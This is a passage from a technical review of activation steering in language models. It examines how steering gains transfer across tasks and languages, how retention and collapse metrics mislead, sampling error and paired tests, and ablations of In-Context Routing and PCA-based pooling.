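| Llama 3.2 3B | +4.66 | +3.74 | +1.54 |

All eight transfers are positive. On three of the four models, the gain on logic is larger than the gain on mathematics, the subject the vector was trained for. That would be remarkable transfer, but pass@8 may exaggerate it. LogiQA questions normally have four options, and eight random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time. A vector that only made the eight answers more varied could therefore raise the score without improving the model's logic. Accuracy on a single attempt would be a better measure.

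The programming results are more convincing, because random guesses almost never produce a working program. The gains are smaller but sizeable compared with the starting scores. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 5.74% to 8.20%, and Qwen3 4B from 30.47% to 33.47%.

These results don't show that adding a mathematics vector to an ordinary model improves its code. The model's weights changed throughout training, and Le and colleagues refitted the vector at every step. The model had also practised on hinted questions, so it may have developed a way of working that the vector then switches on. With the vector off, the trained Qwen models did about as well in competition mathematics as models that had ordinary reinforcement learning, so the comparison there isn't with a damaged model. There is no such check for logic or code.

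Transfer within mathematics is also modest. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) derives vectors that prolong a model's reasoning from GSM8K and tests them on the harder problems of MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 36.4% to 38.2%, or nine more problems out of 500. Vectors for logical reasoning may also transfer to GSM8K. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they remain useful there, but GSM8K mixes several types of reasoning, so the result doesn't show which of them carried over.

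The clearest reported failure concerns a more complicated intervention. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) use a fitted matrix to translate one model's activations (the teacher's) into another's (the student's), then replace part of the student's activation with the translation. With the best settings for each of 20 model pairs, this corrected between 14% and 50% of the student's errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, counting only questions the teacher got right. On GSM8K the range was 8.5% to 43.3%.

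The matrices fitted on one subject failed to predict activations on the other. Their $R^2$ within a subject was about 0.5 on TruthfulQA and 0.4 on GSM8K, but it fell to −3.83 when a matrix fitted on TruthfulQA was tested on GSM8K, and to −1.73 in the other direction. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reasoning occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. There may be a simpler explanation: $R^2$ can be very negative when a matrix gets only the average activation wrong, and the two datasets have very different averages. A bad fit also doesn't have to mean bad steering. Across their pairs of models, the quality of the fit within a subject had almost no correlation with the share of errors corrected ($r \approx -0.07$).

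## Scores, baselines and sampling error

With M²IV, Qwen2.5 7B gains an average of 4.9 points over the suite's twelve datasets but loses an average of 1.9 points over the four far ones. How well a method appears to work therefore depends a good deal on how one summarises the scores. It also depends on whether a difference of a point or two is larger than the sampling error on test sets this small.

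### Five summary measures

Absolute accuracy is the share of items that the steered model gets right. It mostly reflects how hard the dataset is. With In-Context Routing (ICR), Qwen scores 95.0% on COPA and 41.4% on SST-5, although ICR added only 3 points on COPA and 10 on SST-5. The gain removes most of this effect by subtracting the zero-shot score:

$$g = a_{\text{steered}} - a_{\text{zero-shot}}$$

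Retained gain compares the average gain on shifted tasks with the average gain on the fitting tasks:

$$R = \frac{\bar g_{\text{shifted}}}{\bar g_{\text{fitting}}}$$

A method that gains 12 points on its fitting tasks and 6 elsewhere retains 50%. The collapse count is the number of datasets with a negative gain, however small. The worst-dataset score is the smallest gain on any shifted dataset. (One could take the lowest accuracy instead, but that would nearly always pick out the hardest dataset.)

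The accuracies that Li and colleagues report give these values, in percentage points except for the collapse counts:

| Model | Method | Fitting | Near | Far | All twelve | Collapses | Worst shifted dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | I2CL | +10.5 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +4.5 | 2 | −2.0 |
| | LIVE | +11.4 | +3.9 | +1.0 | +6.1 | 2 | −0.8 |
| | M²IV | +11.8 | +2.8 | +2.4 | +6.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
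| | ICR | +12.4 | +9.8 | +5.2 | +9.3 | 0 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | I2CL | +10.3 | +2.1 | −1.1 | +4.5 | 3 | −3.3 |
| | LIVE | +11.5 | +0.2 | −1.3 | +4.4 | 4 | −5.0 |
| | M²IV | +12.1 | +1.9 | −1.9 | +4.9 | 3 | −7.9 |
| | ICR | +12.7 | +11.9 | +2.0 | +8.9 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | I2CL | +4.8 | −0.3 | −7.0 | −0.4 | 8 | −17.0 |
| | LIVE | +6.0 | +0.5 | −5.3 | +0.9 | 5 | −13.2 |
| | M²IV | +6.8 | +2.0 | −4.3 | +1.9 | 5 | −10.8 |
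| | ICR | +9.8 | +3.7 | +2.3 | +5.8 | 0 | +0.6 |

On Llama 2 and Qwen, all four methods gain between 10 and 13 points on the fitting tasks, so ICR's lead comes mainly from the shifted tasks. On Llama 2, ICR retains 79% of its gain on the near group and 42% on the far group, compared with 24% and 20% for M²IV. On Qwen, ICR retains 94% on the near group and 16% on the far group.

That 94% depends on one dataset, MR, which supplies 25.0 of the 35.8 points (70%) that ICR gains across Qwen's three near datasets. Most of MR's sentences also appear in the collection used to build SST-2. Without MR, the average near gain falls from 11.9 to 5.4 points, and the retained gain falls from 94% to 43%.

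The denominator can also mislead. On Llama 2, AGNews and TREC account for three quarters of ICR's gain on the fitting tasks. ICR gains only 4.8 points on PIQA and 2.4 on CSQA, and it gains almost the same on the far datasets that share their templates (5.0 on COPA and 2.4 on AI2SciE). Across all three models, its average gain is 3.4 points on PIQA and CSQA and 3.2 on COPA and AI2SciE. Much of the apparent loss between fitting and far tasks therefore comes from comparing option-letter tasks with two word-label tasks on which ICR works unusually well. It's fairer to compare each shifted dataset with the fitting task most like it.

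The measures can also rank methods differently on safety. On Qwen, LIVE has more collapses than M²IV, but M²IV has the larger worst loss. The worst-dataset score tends to be too low because it is the smallest of several noisy numbers. If a vector had no effect on any of seven datasets and each gain had a standard error of 2 points, the worst gain would still be about −2.7 points on average.

### What a twelve-dataset average hides

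The average gain weights each group by its number of datasets:

$$\bar g = \tfrac{5}{12}\,\bar g_{\text{fitting}} + \tfrac{3}{12}\,\bar g_{\text{near}} + \tfrac{4}{12}\,\bar g_{\text{far}}$$

A method that gained 12 points on the fitting tasks and nothing anywhere else would gain 5 points on average. On Qwen, the three vector methods gain 4.4 to 4.9 points on average, about the same as a method with no transfer would. On Llama 3.1, LIVE and M²IV have positive averages even though both lose more than 4 points on the far group.

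Li and colleagues mix two kinds of average in a passage about out-of-domain tasks. They report that ICR beats the best vector method by 3.0 points on Llama 2 and 6.5 on Qwen, and beats few-shot prompting by 2.7 on Qwen. The 3.0 and 2.7 are differences between averages over all twelve datasets, which include the fitting tasks. The 6.5 matches ICR's average lead over M²IV on the seven shifted datasets, although I2CL did slightly better than M²IV there. On the seven shifted datasets, ICR leads the best vector method by 4.6 points on Llama 2 and 6.0 on Qwen, and few-shot prompting by 5.4 on Qwen. Readers can't tell from the text that the reported figures understate two of the three leads.

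### How precise is one score?

A test set is a sample, and another sample of similar items would give a somewhat different score. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true accuracy. With 500 items, the standard error is 2.2 points at 50% accuracy and 1.3 points at 90%. CB has only 56 items, so the standard error of ICR's 46.4% on Llama 2 is 6.7 points, and the true accuracy could plausibly be from 33% to 60%. COPA probably has 100 items, since its zero-shot, few-shot and ICR scores are whole numbers on all three models. Its standard error would then be nearly 5 points.

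A gain is the difference between two scores, and both have sampling error. If the steered and unsteered models answered separate samples of 500 questions each, with both accuracies near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points. But they normally answer the same questions, so an unusually easy sample raises both scores, and its effect on the difference mostly cancels out. A paired comparison is therefore more precise.

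### The paired exact test

Let $b$ be the number of items that the unsteered model gets wrong and the steered model gets right, and $c$ the number for which the reverse is true. The gain is $(b-c)/n$. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, have no effect on it. If steering has no systematic effect, each changed item is equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test computes how often such tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

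$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if $p$ is below 0.05.

On CB, ICR raised Llama 2's score from 21 correct answers to 26. The $p$-value is lowest if steering corrected five items and spoiled none, and even then it is $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, above the 0.05 threshold. If steering corrected ten and spoiled five, $p$ is 0.30. ICR's largest far gain on this model could therefore easily be luck.

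The same reasoning puts a limit on each of the other far gains on Llama 2:

| Dataset | Items | Extra correct answers with ICR | Most changed items for which $p < 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | 5 | Never significant |
| COPA | Probably 100 | 5 | Never significant |
| CREAK | 500 | 23 | About 125 |
| AI2SciE | 500 | 12 | 30 |

On AI2SciE, the gain is significant only if steering changed the outcome on at most 30 of the 500 items. That seems unlikely for a model that gets about 35% of the questions right and is probably guessing at many of them. The gain on CREAK might be significant. The near gain on SST-5, 64 extra correct answers, is significant however many other items changed. A significant gain can still come from a preference for one label, as the results on MRPC suggest.

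The test requires the outcome for every item, so nobody can run it on the published table. Publishing a list of which items each run got right and wrong would be enough.

The comparison also requires both models to have answered the same items. This is doubtful for the vector methods on CB. Eight of their nine CB scores across the three models are impossible with 56 items, whether they come from one run or an average of three. All nine are multiples of 0.2, as scores on 500 items would be. Li and colleagues may have tested the vector methods on a different sample from the zero-shot model. If so, part of each CB gain or loss comes from the difference between samples.

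#### Errors in a group average

Averaging over datasets reduces the error, but the small datasets limit the reduction because they count as much as the large ones. If steering changes the outcome on one item in five, the standard error of the gain is about 6.0 points on CB, 4.5 on COPA and 2.0 on each of the other two far datasets. The average of the four has a standard error of 2.0 points, and CB and COPA contribute 87% of its variance.

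ICR's far gain of 5.2 points on Llama 2 is more than twice that, so it is probably real, even though none of its parts is convincing alone. The gain of 2.0 points on Qwen is less certain. Qwen gets most of these items right without steering, so fewer outcomes can change. If one in ten changes, the standard error is 1.4 points and the gain could be due to chance.

#### Why three seeds don't help much

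The three seeds that Li and colleagues average over can affect how the router starts, the order of the training data and perhaps the choice of test items. If the test items stay the same, the variance of the averaged score is roughly

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{3}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs. More seeds shrink only the second term. On CB with ICR, the first term alone gives a standard error of 6.7 points. If runs differ by 3 points, averaging three of them gives a total of 6.9, and averaging a thousand gives 6.7.

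Drawing new test items with each seed would help on the larger datasets, but CB has only 56 items to draw from. Three runs with identical scores would show only that training is stable. The spread between seeds is still worth reporting, because it shows how much a single run's score depends on chance.

### Recounting the collapses

The vector methods have 32 collapses across the three models, nine of which are losses of one percentage point or less. On Llama 2, for example, LIVE answers 173 AI2SciE items correctly (34.6%), compared with 174 zero-shot (34.8%). I2CL's eight collapses on Llama 3.1 include a loss of one item on MR and a loss of 85 items on AI2SciE, which count equally.

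Without item-level answers, we can only treat the two scores as coming from separate samples, which usually overstates the uncertainty. On this basis, four of the 32 losses exceed two standard errors. Three are on AI2SciE with Llama 3.1, where the losses are 11 to 17 points, and the fourth is I2CL's loss of 6.8 points on CREAK with the same model. The CREAK loss is barely above two standard errors, and chance alone would produce one or two such losses among 108 comparisons (three methods, three models and twelve datasets). The AI2SciE losses are between four and six standard errors, so they are almost certainly real. With a paired test, a few more losses would probably pass the two-standard-error threshold.

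A vector that changed answers at random, with no effect on average, would fall below zero-shot on about half the datasets. M²IV fell below zero-shot on three of Qwen's seven shifted datasets, so that count alone is not evidence of harm, although its loss of 7.9 points on CB might be. ICR's results are more informative, because it beat zero-shot on all seven datasets with each of the three models. If each result were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a given model would show seven gains only once in 128 tries. Many of these gains are tiny, and Li and colleagues may have chosen some settings using the same test sets, but seven small gains together are better evidence than any one of them.

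A more useful count would include only losses larger than some margin, such as 3 points, that also pass the paired test. Researchers would need to choose the margin before seeing any scores.

### Comparisons that a result needs

A gain on a shifted task can have several explanations that have nothing to do with transfer, and so can the lack of one. Each of these comparisons tests a different explanation:

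| Compare the steered score with | To rule out |
|---|---|
| The zero-shot score | The model could already do this without steering |
| The few-shot score, with demonstrations from the target task | The model has no further ability to bring out |
| The constant-answer score | The vector only makes the most common answer more likely |
| A random direction of the same length, at the same layer and tokens | Any push of this size would have the same effect |
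| A vector fitted on the target task | This kind of steering fails on the task even without a shift |

The suite covers only part of this list. It lacks constant-answer scores, demonstrations from the shifted tasks, and vectors known to be fitted on those tasks. Separate runs fitted on each target task would provide a useful reference, since Li and colleagues (in their I2CL paper) and Woo and colleagues both report accuracy close to few-shot prompting when they fit their methods this way.

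#### What random directions achieved

Li and colleagues did test random directions, on Llama 2. They replaced the eight directions from PCA with eight random perpendicular ones and trained the router as before. They also varied the number of PCA directions. These are the average accuracies, in percent, with the zero-shot averages for comparison:

| Directions | Fitting | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
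| None (zero-shot) | 55.4 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Eight random | 63.9 | 48.1 | 46.7 |
| Four from PCA | 67.8 | 57.5 | 45.6 |
| Eight from PCA | 67.7 | 57.3 | 52.0 |
| Twelve from PCA | 53.2 | 54.4 | 43.4 |

On the fitting tasks, ICR gained 12.4 points, and random directions alone produced 8.5 of them. Most of the gain on these tasks thus requires only a trained router, so a good in-domain score is weak evidence that the directions mean anything. On the near tasks, random directions gained almost nothing, while all three PCA versions gained 7 to 10 points, which is good evidence that the PCA directions help under a near shift.

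The evidence is weaker on the far tasks. Eight PCA directions did best, but random directions did slightly better than four PCA directions and 3 points better than twelve. Li and colleagues conclude that out-of-domain robustness depends on the directions that PCA finds, but the far results fit this conclusion in only one of the three settings. Repeating the test with several random sets would show how much of these differences is noise.

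Another control uses the same data and recipe but shuffles the labels. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, randomly divide their training examples into two groups and take the mean difference between them. The resulting vector comes from the same kind of text as the real one but should not systematically favour the target behaviour.

### Retention across languages

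Yang and colleagues compare 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method has to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept ($C$), for addressing the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

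$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three part scores, so it is 0 if any part is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, while a fluent answer that strongly expresses the concept gets 0 if it ignores the question.

To test transfer, they choose one strength per method using English prompts. They then apply the method with that strength to matching prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is

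$$\text{Ret} = \frac{\tfrac14\left(\Delta O_{\text{zh}} + \Delta O_{\text{ko}} + \Delta O_{\text{it}} + \Delta O_{\text{es}}\right)}{\Delta O_{\text{en}}}$$

where each $\Delta O$ is the improvement over the unsteered model in the same language. This is the retained gain with English as the fitting domain. Because every language has its own baseline, a model that is simply worse at Korean doesn't lower the ratio directly.

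The table shows four methods on the smaller model. Prompting gives the model a written instruction to express the concept. A-PSR learns a direction and adjusts its strength at each token, and FLAS trains a network to move the activations. In each pair, the first number is for English and the second is the average for the other languages.

| Method | Rise in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention |
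|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 | 92% |
| Mean difference | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06, 0.47 | 0.67, 0.57 | 0.15, 0.28 | 43% |

Retention is a single ratio, so it doesn't show that the mean difference and FLAS have similar scores for different reasons. The mean difference expresses the concept as strongly as in English but does more than twice as much damage to relevance and fluency. FLAS loses more than half of the intended effect.

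The first pattern is more common. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect on the smaller model, 11 lose more relevance in the other languages and 9 lose more fluency. On the larger model, the counts are 14 and 10 out of 15. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé also score intended effects and side effects separately, and find that the intended effect mostly carries over to a second test set while side effects worsen under a shift. A suite with only forced-choice answers therefore has a serious gap, because fixed labels can't show a loss of relevance or fluency.

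Prompting is also a hard baseline to beat. In tests by Yang and colleagues, any activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt also had greater side effects overall. A paper on steering in free text should therefore include a prompt that simply asks for the behaviour.

#### When the gain is small to begin with

On the larger model, the control with shuffled labels improves the overall score by 0.0267 in English and by 0.0278 in the other languages. Its retention, the second improvement divided by the first, would be 104%, although the control has almost no effect in any language. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting retention only when the English improvement is at least 0.1.

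The threshold helps, but weak methods still have the highest ratios. Linear Probe, which uses the weights of a simple classifier as its direction, has the highest at 123% because its improvement rises from 0.21 to 0.26. Prompting retains 95%, but its improvement in English is 1.03, almost five times Linear Probe's. LAT just passes the threshold with an improvement of 0.106 and has a ratio of 102%. PCA just misses it with 0.096 and would otherwise have had the highest ratio, at 149%.

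The problem comes from dividing by a small, noisy number. If the two gains are independent, the standard error of their ratio is approximately

$$\text{SE}(R) \approx \frac{1}{|\bar g_{\text{fitting}}|}\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{shifted}}^2 + R^2\,\text{SE}_{\text{fitting}}^2}$$

If both gains have standard errors of 2 points and the true ratio is 50%, the ratio's standard error is 19 percentage points when the fitting gain is 12 points, and 112 percentage points when the fitting gain is 2 points. The approximation used to calculate the standard error is also unreliable in the second case.

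Llama 3.1's results on SST-2 and MR show how retention ratios can mislead. ICR gains 0.8 points on SST-2 and 1.4 on MR, so its retention is 175%. I2CL loses 1.4 points on SST-2 and 0.2 on MR, so its retention is 14% even though both changes are losses. LIVE's gain on SST-2 is zero, so its ratio is undefined. It's better to report both gains with their standard errors, and to add the ratio only when the gain on the first dataset is several times its standard error.

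### Stress tests at a fixed strength

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the questions the same and changes what surrounds them or how they are written. It tests steering in several models on eight sets of two-option questions about behaviours such as refusal and hallucination. Each method's strength is chosen on separate calibration data and then kept fixed, as it would have to be in practice. The score is the average probability the model gives to the answer showing the target behaviour.

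This table shows the refusal results for contrastive activation addition, the mean-difference recipe that Panickssery and colleagues used:

| Condition | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, plain prompt | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Steered, plain prompt | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Steered, with an assigned role | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
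| Steered, with a rule about which side to take | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Steered, options numbered 1 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Steered, question encoded in Base64 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Lowest retention | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The most damaging change overall was encoding the text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and symbols that a program can convert back. Relabelling the options had little effect on three of the models. Fitting the vector on only a tenth of the data moved these scores by at most 0.03.

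Ding and colleagues call a method robust if its lowest retention is at least 0.80. Using the lowest value is sensible because an average can hide a failure. For example, ITI averaged 0.98 on Llama 2 13B but fell to 0.65 under one of the changes tested. Of the eight combinations of model and method in their summary, only contrastive activation addition on Gemma 7B passed.

That pass means very little, because their retention divides one absolute score by another:

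$$\text{Ret}_{\text{APC}} = \frac{\text{score under stress}}{\text{score on plain prompts}}$$

Gemma passed even though its score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which is about what guessing gives on two-option questions. Llama 2 7B fell to roughly the same score but failed because it had started at 0.77. The test is easier to pass when the steering is weaker to begin with. A model that does no better than guessing under stress has a retention of 0.5 divided by its plain score, so it passes whenever its plain score is 0.625 or lower.

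The accuracies behind these results mostly come in steps of 0.02, which suggests 50 questions per behaviour and a standard error of 0.06 or 0.07. Changes of a few hundredths under an assigned role or new numbering are therefore hard to interpret. For Llama 2 7B, the hallucination scores on plain prompts are identical to those for another behaviour, willingness to be corrected, for the unsteered model and all four methods. One of those methods then reportedly improves from 0.28 to between 0.62 and 0.73 when the prompts are altered, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. Ding and colleagues use the drop from 0.78 to 0.49 under Base64 as an example, but its 0.78 baseline is unreliable.

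The stress tables also lack scores for the unsteered models. Without them, we can't tell whether Base64 weakens the steering or whether these models can't decode the question. Likewise, the assigned role alone may have raised refusal on Llama 2 13B. With those scores, we could calculate the retained gain by dividing the gain under stress by the gain on plain prompts. If unsteered Gemma 7B also scores about 0.48 on encoded questions, its retained gain is zero, even though the published ratio is 0.83.

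## What the pattern of results says about the method

In-domain, near and far scores are more informative together than apart, because different faults in a method lower different ones. The ablations of In-Context Routing (ICR) are a good place to see this. In each one, Li and colleagues change one part of the method and rerun the tests on Llama 2 7B. The standard version uses eight directions from PCA, acts on the last third of the layers, and extracts its directions from prompts with five demonstrations per class. These are the gains over zero-shot, in percentage points:

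| Version | Fitting | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +12.4 | +9.8 | +5.2 |
| Four directions | +12.4 | +10.0 | −1.2 |
| Twelve directions | −2.2 | +6.9 | −3.4 |
| Eight random directions | +8.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| First third of the layers | −14.8 | +0.2 | −5.8 |
| Middle third of the layers | +4.9 | +8.8 | −9.5 |
| All layers | −6.8 | −6.1 | −6.6 |
| Three demonstrations per class | +6.7 | +4.9 | +2.0 |
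| Seven demonstrations per class | +11.4 | +9.4 | +3.4 |
| Demonstrations similar to the question | +11.9 | +7.5 | +2.6 |
| No penalty on the gates | +12.4 | +7.8 | −4.7 |

### Reading the ablations

The fitting column shows that ICR with twelve directions scores below zero-shot even on the tasks it was trained on. The twelve include the standard eight, and the router could have set the other four weights to zero, so the training probably went wrong. Li and colleagues also found this version less stable across runs. Its far score is therefore poor evidence that twelve directions are too many. Acting on the first third of the layers, or on all of them, also lowers the fitting scores, so there is no gain to test for transfer.

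Random directions keep most of the fitting gain. The near scores distinguish them from PCA directions more clearly, with a gap of 9 points instead of 4.

Using four directions instead of eight lowers only the far score, by 6.4 points. Li and colleagues think that four are too few to hold the variety that transfer needs. If so, directions five to eight help on other tasks but not on the ones that supplied them. But CB has only 56 items and a quarter of the weight in the far average, so about fourteen different answers on CB could produce the whole drop. CB changed by more than that when the penalty on the gates was removed, accounting for 7.1 of the 9.9 points lost on the far group. Li and colleagues don't give scores by dataset for the rank ablation, so we can't tell whether the same thing happened there.

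Intervening on the middle layers gives a stranger pattern. Performance improves more on the near tasks than on the fitting tasks, but falls on the far tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that small changes to attention grow as they pass through the later layers. This would explain the loss on the far tasks, but we would then expect some of the same damage on the near tasks. A shift in which labels the model prefers could help on the near tasks and hurt on the far ones, and counting the answers by label would show whether such a shift occurred.

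Choosing demonstrations by their similarity to the question lowers the score by 0.5 points on the fitting tasks, 2.3 on the near ones and 2.6 on the far ones. Li and colleagues conclude that variety among the demonstrations matters for transfer. The order of the losses is consistent with this, but the loss on the far tasks is close to the sampling error and hardly larger than the 1.8 points lost by going from five demonstrations per class to seven. Similar texts also tend to have the same label, so choosing by similarity may have unbalanced the labels as well as reduced variety.

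### Why fitting on several tasks should help

Li and colleagues expect pooling the five fitting tasks to bring out what they have in common. Steering vectors show how much it could help. Split the vector fitted on task $i$ into a shared part and a task part, as with text domains, so that $v_i = s + d_i$. The sum of $k$ such vectors contains $ks$. If the task parts are independent, they are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and their sum has a length of only about $\sqrt{k}\,|d|$. The average vector $\bar v$ therefore turns towards $s$ as $k$ grows:

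$$\cos(\bar v, s) = \frac{|s|}{\sqrt{|s|^2 + |d|^2/k}}$$

When both parts have the same length, the cosine rises from 0.71 with one task to 0.91 with five. The result is different if the task parts are longer or resemble each other:

| Task parts | One task | Three tasks | Five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length as $s$, independent | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Three times as long as $s$, independent | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
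| Same length as $s$, cosine of 0.5 with each other | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Long task parts can hide a shared part almost completely. When the task parts are three times as long as $s$, the vectors from two tasks have a cosine of only 0.1. This may help reconcile two papers on truthfulness. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to detect true answers on different datasets use perpendicular directions, and concludes that there is no universal direction. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) looks for one by pooling 49 datasets from 17 tasks, with some tasks held out. Pooling 49 vectors with task parts this long would raise the cosine with $s$ to 0.92, so near-perpendicular vectors don't rule out a shared part.

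If there is no shared part, pooling has nothing to add up. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly derives that when a transformer is trained on many tasks, diversity speeds up learning only if the tasks share some structure.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for steering, because tasks with the same prompt format may have similar task parts. If they do, adding more of these tasks would not raise the cosine above 0.82. *From Stories to Features* (2026) provides some evidence of this similarity, from vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as comforting and tormenting. Changing the prompt format moved the vectors in much the same way whatever the concept. Ten directions accounted for 71–75% of the movement, compared with the 0.2–0.3% expected from random movement. Fitting on many concepts in one format would therefore not average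 out the effect of the format.

#### The version with covariances

ICR runs PCA instead of averaging vectors, so what counts is how much the queries and keys vary in each direction. For task $t$, Li and colleagues assume the covariance

$$\Sigma_t = S\Lambda S^\top + B_t\Gamma_t B_t^\top + \sigma^2 I$$

where $S$ holds the shared directions and $\Lambda$ their variances, $B_t$ and $\Gamma_t$ do the same for the task's own directions, and $\sigma^2 I$ is noise of equal size in every direction. If $n_t$ of the $N$ prompts come from task $t$, the expected covariance of the pool is

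$$S\Lambda S^\top + \sum_t \frac{n_t}{N}\,B_t\Gamma_t B_t^\top + \sigma^2 I$$

Shared directions keep their full variance, while the variance of each task's own directions is multiplied by that task's share of the prompts. A third of the prompts come from AGNews, so a direction specific to AGNews still outranks a shared one if its variance within AGNews is more than three times as large. For each of the other four tasks, the variance must be more than six times as large.

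Averaging makes the task-specific variances smaller, but they can't cancel because variances are never negative. Li and colleagues overstate this when they write that the task-specific parts average out until they look like noise. PCA ranks directions by size, regardless of how many tasks share them. *Knowledge Transfer across Multiple Principal Component Analysis Studies* (2024) gives an example in which two datasets share one direction, with a total variance of 4, and each also has a direction of its own, with a total of 6. PCA on the sum ranks the shared direction last of the three, while counting how many datasets have each direction among their top two ranks it first.

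*Anchor PCA* (Seiter, Fries et al., 2026) builds on this idea with a method that favours directions that lead in many domains. In the paper's worked example, ordinary PCA on the pooled data had a slightly lower reconstruction error than Anchor PCA (93.3 compared with 98.5), but when the covariances changed, the error rose to 243.3 for ordinary PCA and 163.4 for Anchor PCA. As with ICR's ablations, nobody could have detected the problem from the original data. Applying Anchor PCA to ICR's prompts would directly test whether shared directions matter.

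Two more assumptions need checking. The tasks' own directions must not line up, and the shared and specific parts must vary independently within each task. *Estimating shared subspace with AJIVE* (Yang and Ma, 2025) shows that pooled PCA can find the wrong directions when these assumptions fail, even in data without noise. It also gives a measure of alignment based on the average of the projections onto each task's own directions. For five tasks, the largest eigenvalue of this average is 0.2 if their directions are perpendicular and 1 if all five have a direction in common. Li and colleagues assume that the task-specific parts are diverse but don't report such a measure.

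A direction that many tasks share may still be useless for steering. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a robot policy that shows how much of a task remains, including on tasks not used to find it. But adding the direction to the activations didn't make the robot act as if it were further along.

Li and colleagues offer some evidence about what ICR's directions contain. They list the tokens that ICR makes more likely on all twelve datasets and point to words associated with reasoning, such as "connections", "signs" and "capture". But these rank 29th, 32nd and 46th. The list begins with "dep", "court" and "forme", and also includes "acres", "pipe" and "bird". The list looks more like a side effect on the vocabulary than evidence of reasoning.

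### Three fitting tasks or five

Li and colleagues also tested pooling directly. One version extracts its directions from AGNews, SST-2 and TREC and trains the router on the same three tasks. Another, standard ICR, adds CSQA and PIQA to both steps. A mixed version extracts directions from only the first three tasks but trains the router on all five. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Answer | Zero-shot | Three tasks | Mixed | Five tasks |
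|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | Word | 25.8 | 35.6 | 29.8 | 38.6 |
| MR | Word | 72.2 | 80.2 | 76.4 | 79.8 |
| MRPC | Letter | 44.4 | 60.4 | 64.0 | 53.4 |
| **Near average** | | 47.5 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| CB | Letter | 37.5 | 37.5 | 32.1 | 46.4 |
| COPA | Letter | 63.0 | 57.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| CREAK | Word | 51.8 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 56.4 |
| AI2SciE | Letter | 34.8 | 34.2 | 30.8 | 37.2 |
| **Far average** | | 46.8 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 52.0 |

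Going from three tasks to five raises the far average from 45.4% to 52.0% and lowers the near average from 58.7% to 57.3%. Li and colleagues take the far gain as support for the pooling argument. But CSQA and PIQA are also the only fitting tasks whose answers are option letters, and three of the four far datasets use letters too.

The three-task version fits the second explanation well. It was trained only on label words, and it improved on only one of the six letter datasets, MRPC, where it gained 16 points. Its score fell by 6 points on COPA, about 1 each on CSQA and PIQA, and 0.6 on AI2SciE, and didn't change on CB. When the two letter tasks were added to the pool, CB, COPA and AI2SciE accounted for 86% of the improvement on the far datasets. Opiełka and colleagues likewise found that function vectors depended more on the answer format than on the concept.

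Greater generality could explain the gains unrelated to letters, which were 3.6 points on CREAK, 3.0 on SST-5 and 4.2 on TREC. However, in the ideal vector case, adding two tasks raises the cosine only from 0.87 to 0.91, so the expected benefit is small, though it would be larger if the task parts are long. MRPC fits neither explanation. Its 7-point loss more than accounts for the fall in the near average, but its scores follow label preferences too closely to be strong evidence.

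The mixed version might have settled the matter, since its router was trained with letter answers but its directions came from word tasks. COPA rose by 8 points over the three-task version, as expected if practice on PIQA's identical layout helps. CB and AI2SciE fell, and the far average stayed at 45.4%. AGNews also dropped, from 86.4% to 65.0%, which is below its zero-shot score. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to conflicting training signals. But the router receives each question as input, so it could have kept its old settings for news items, and this may be another case of training that went wrong.

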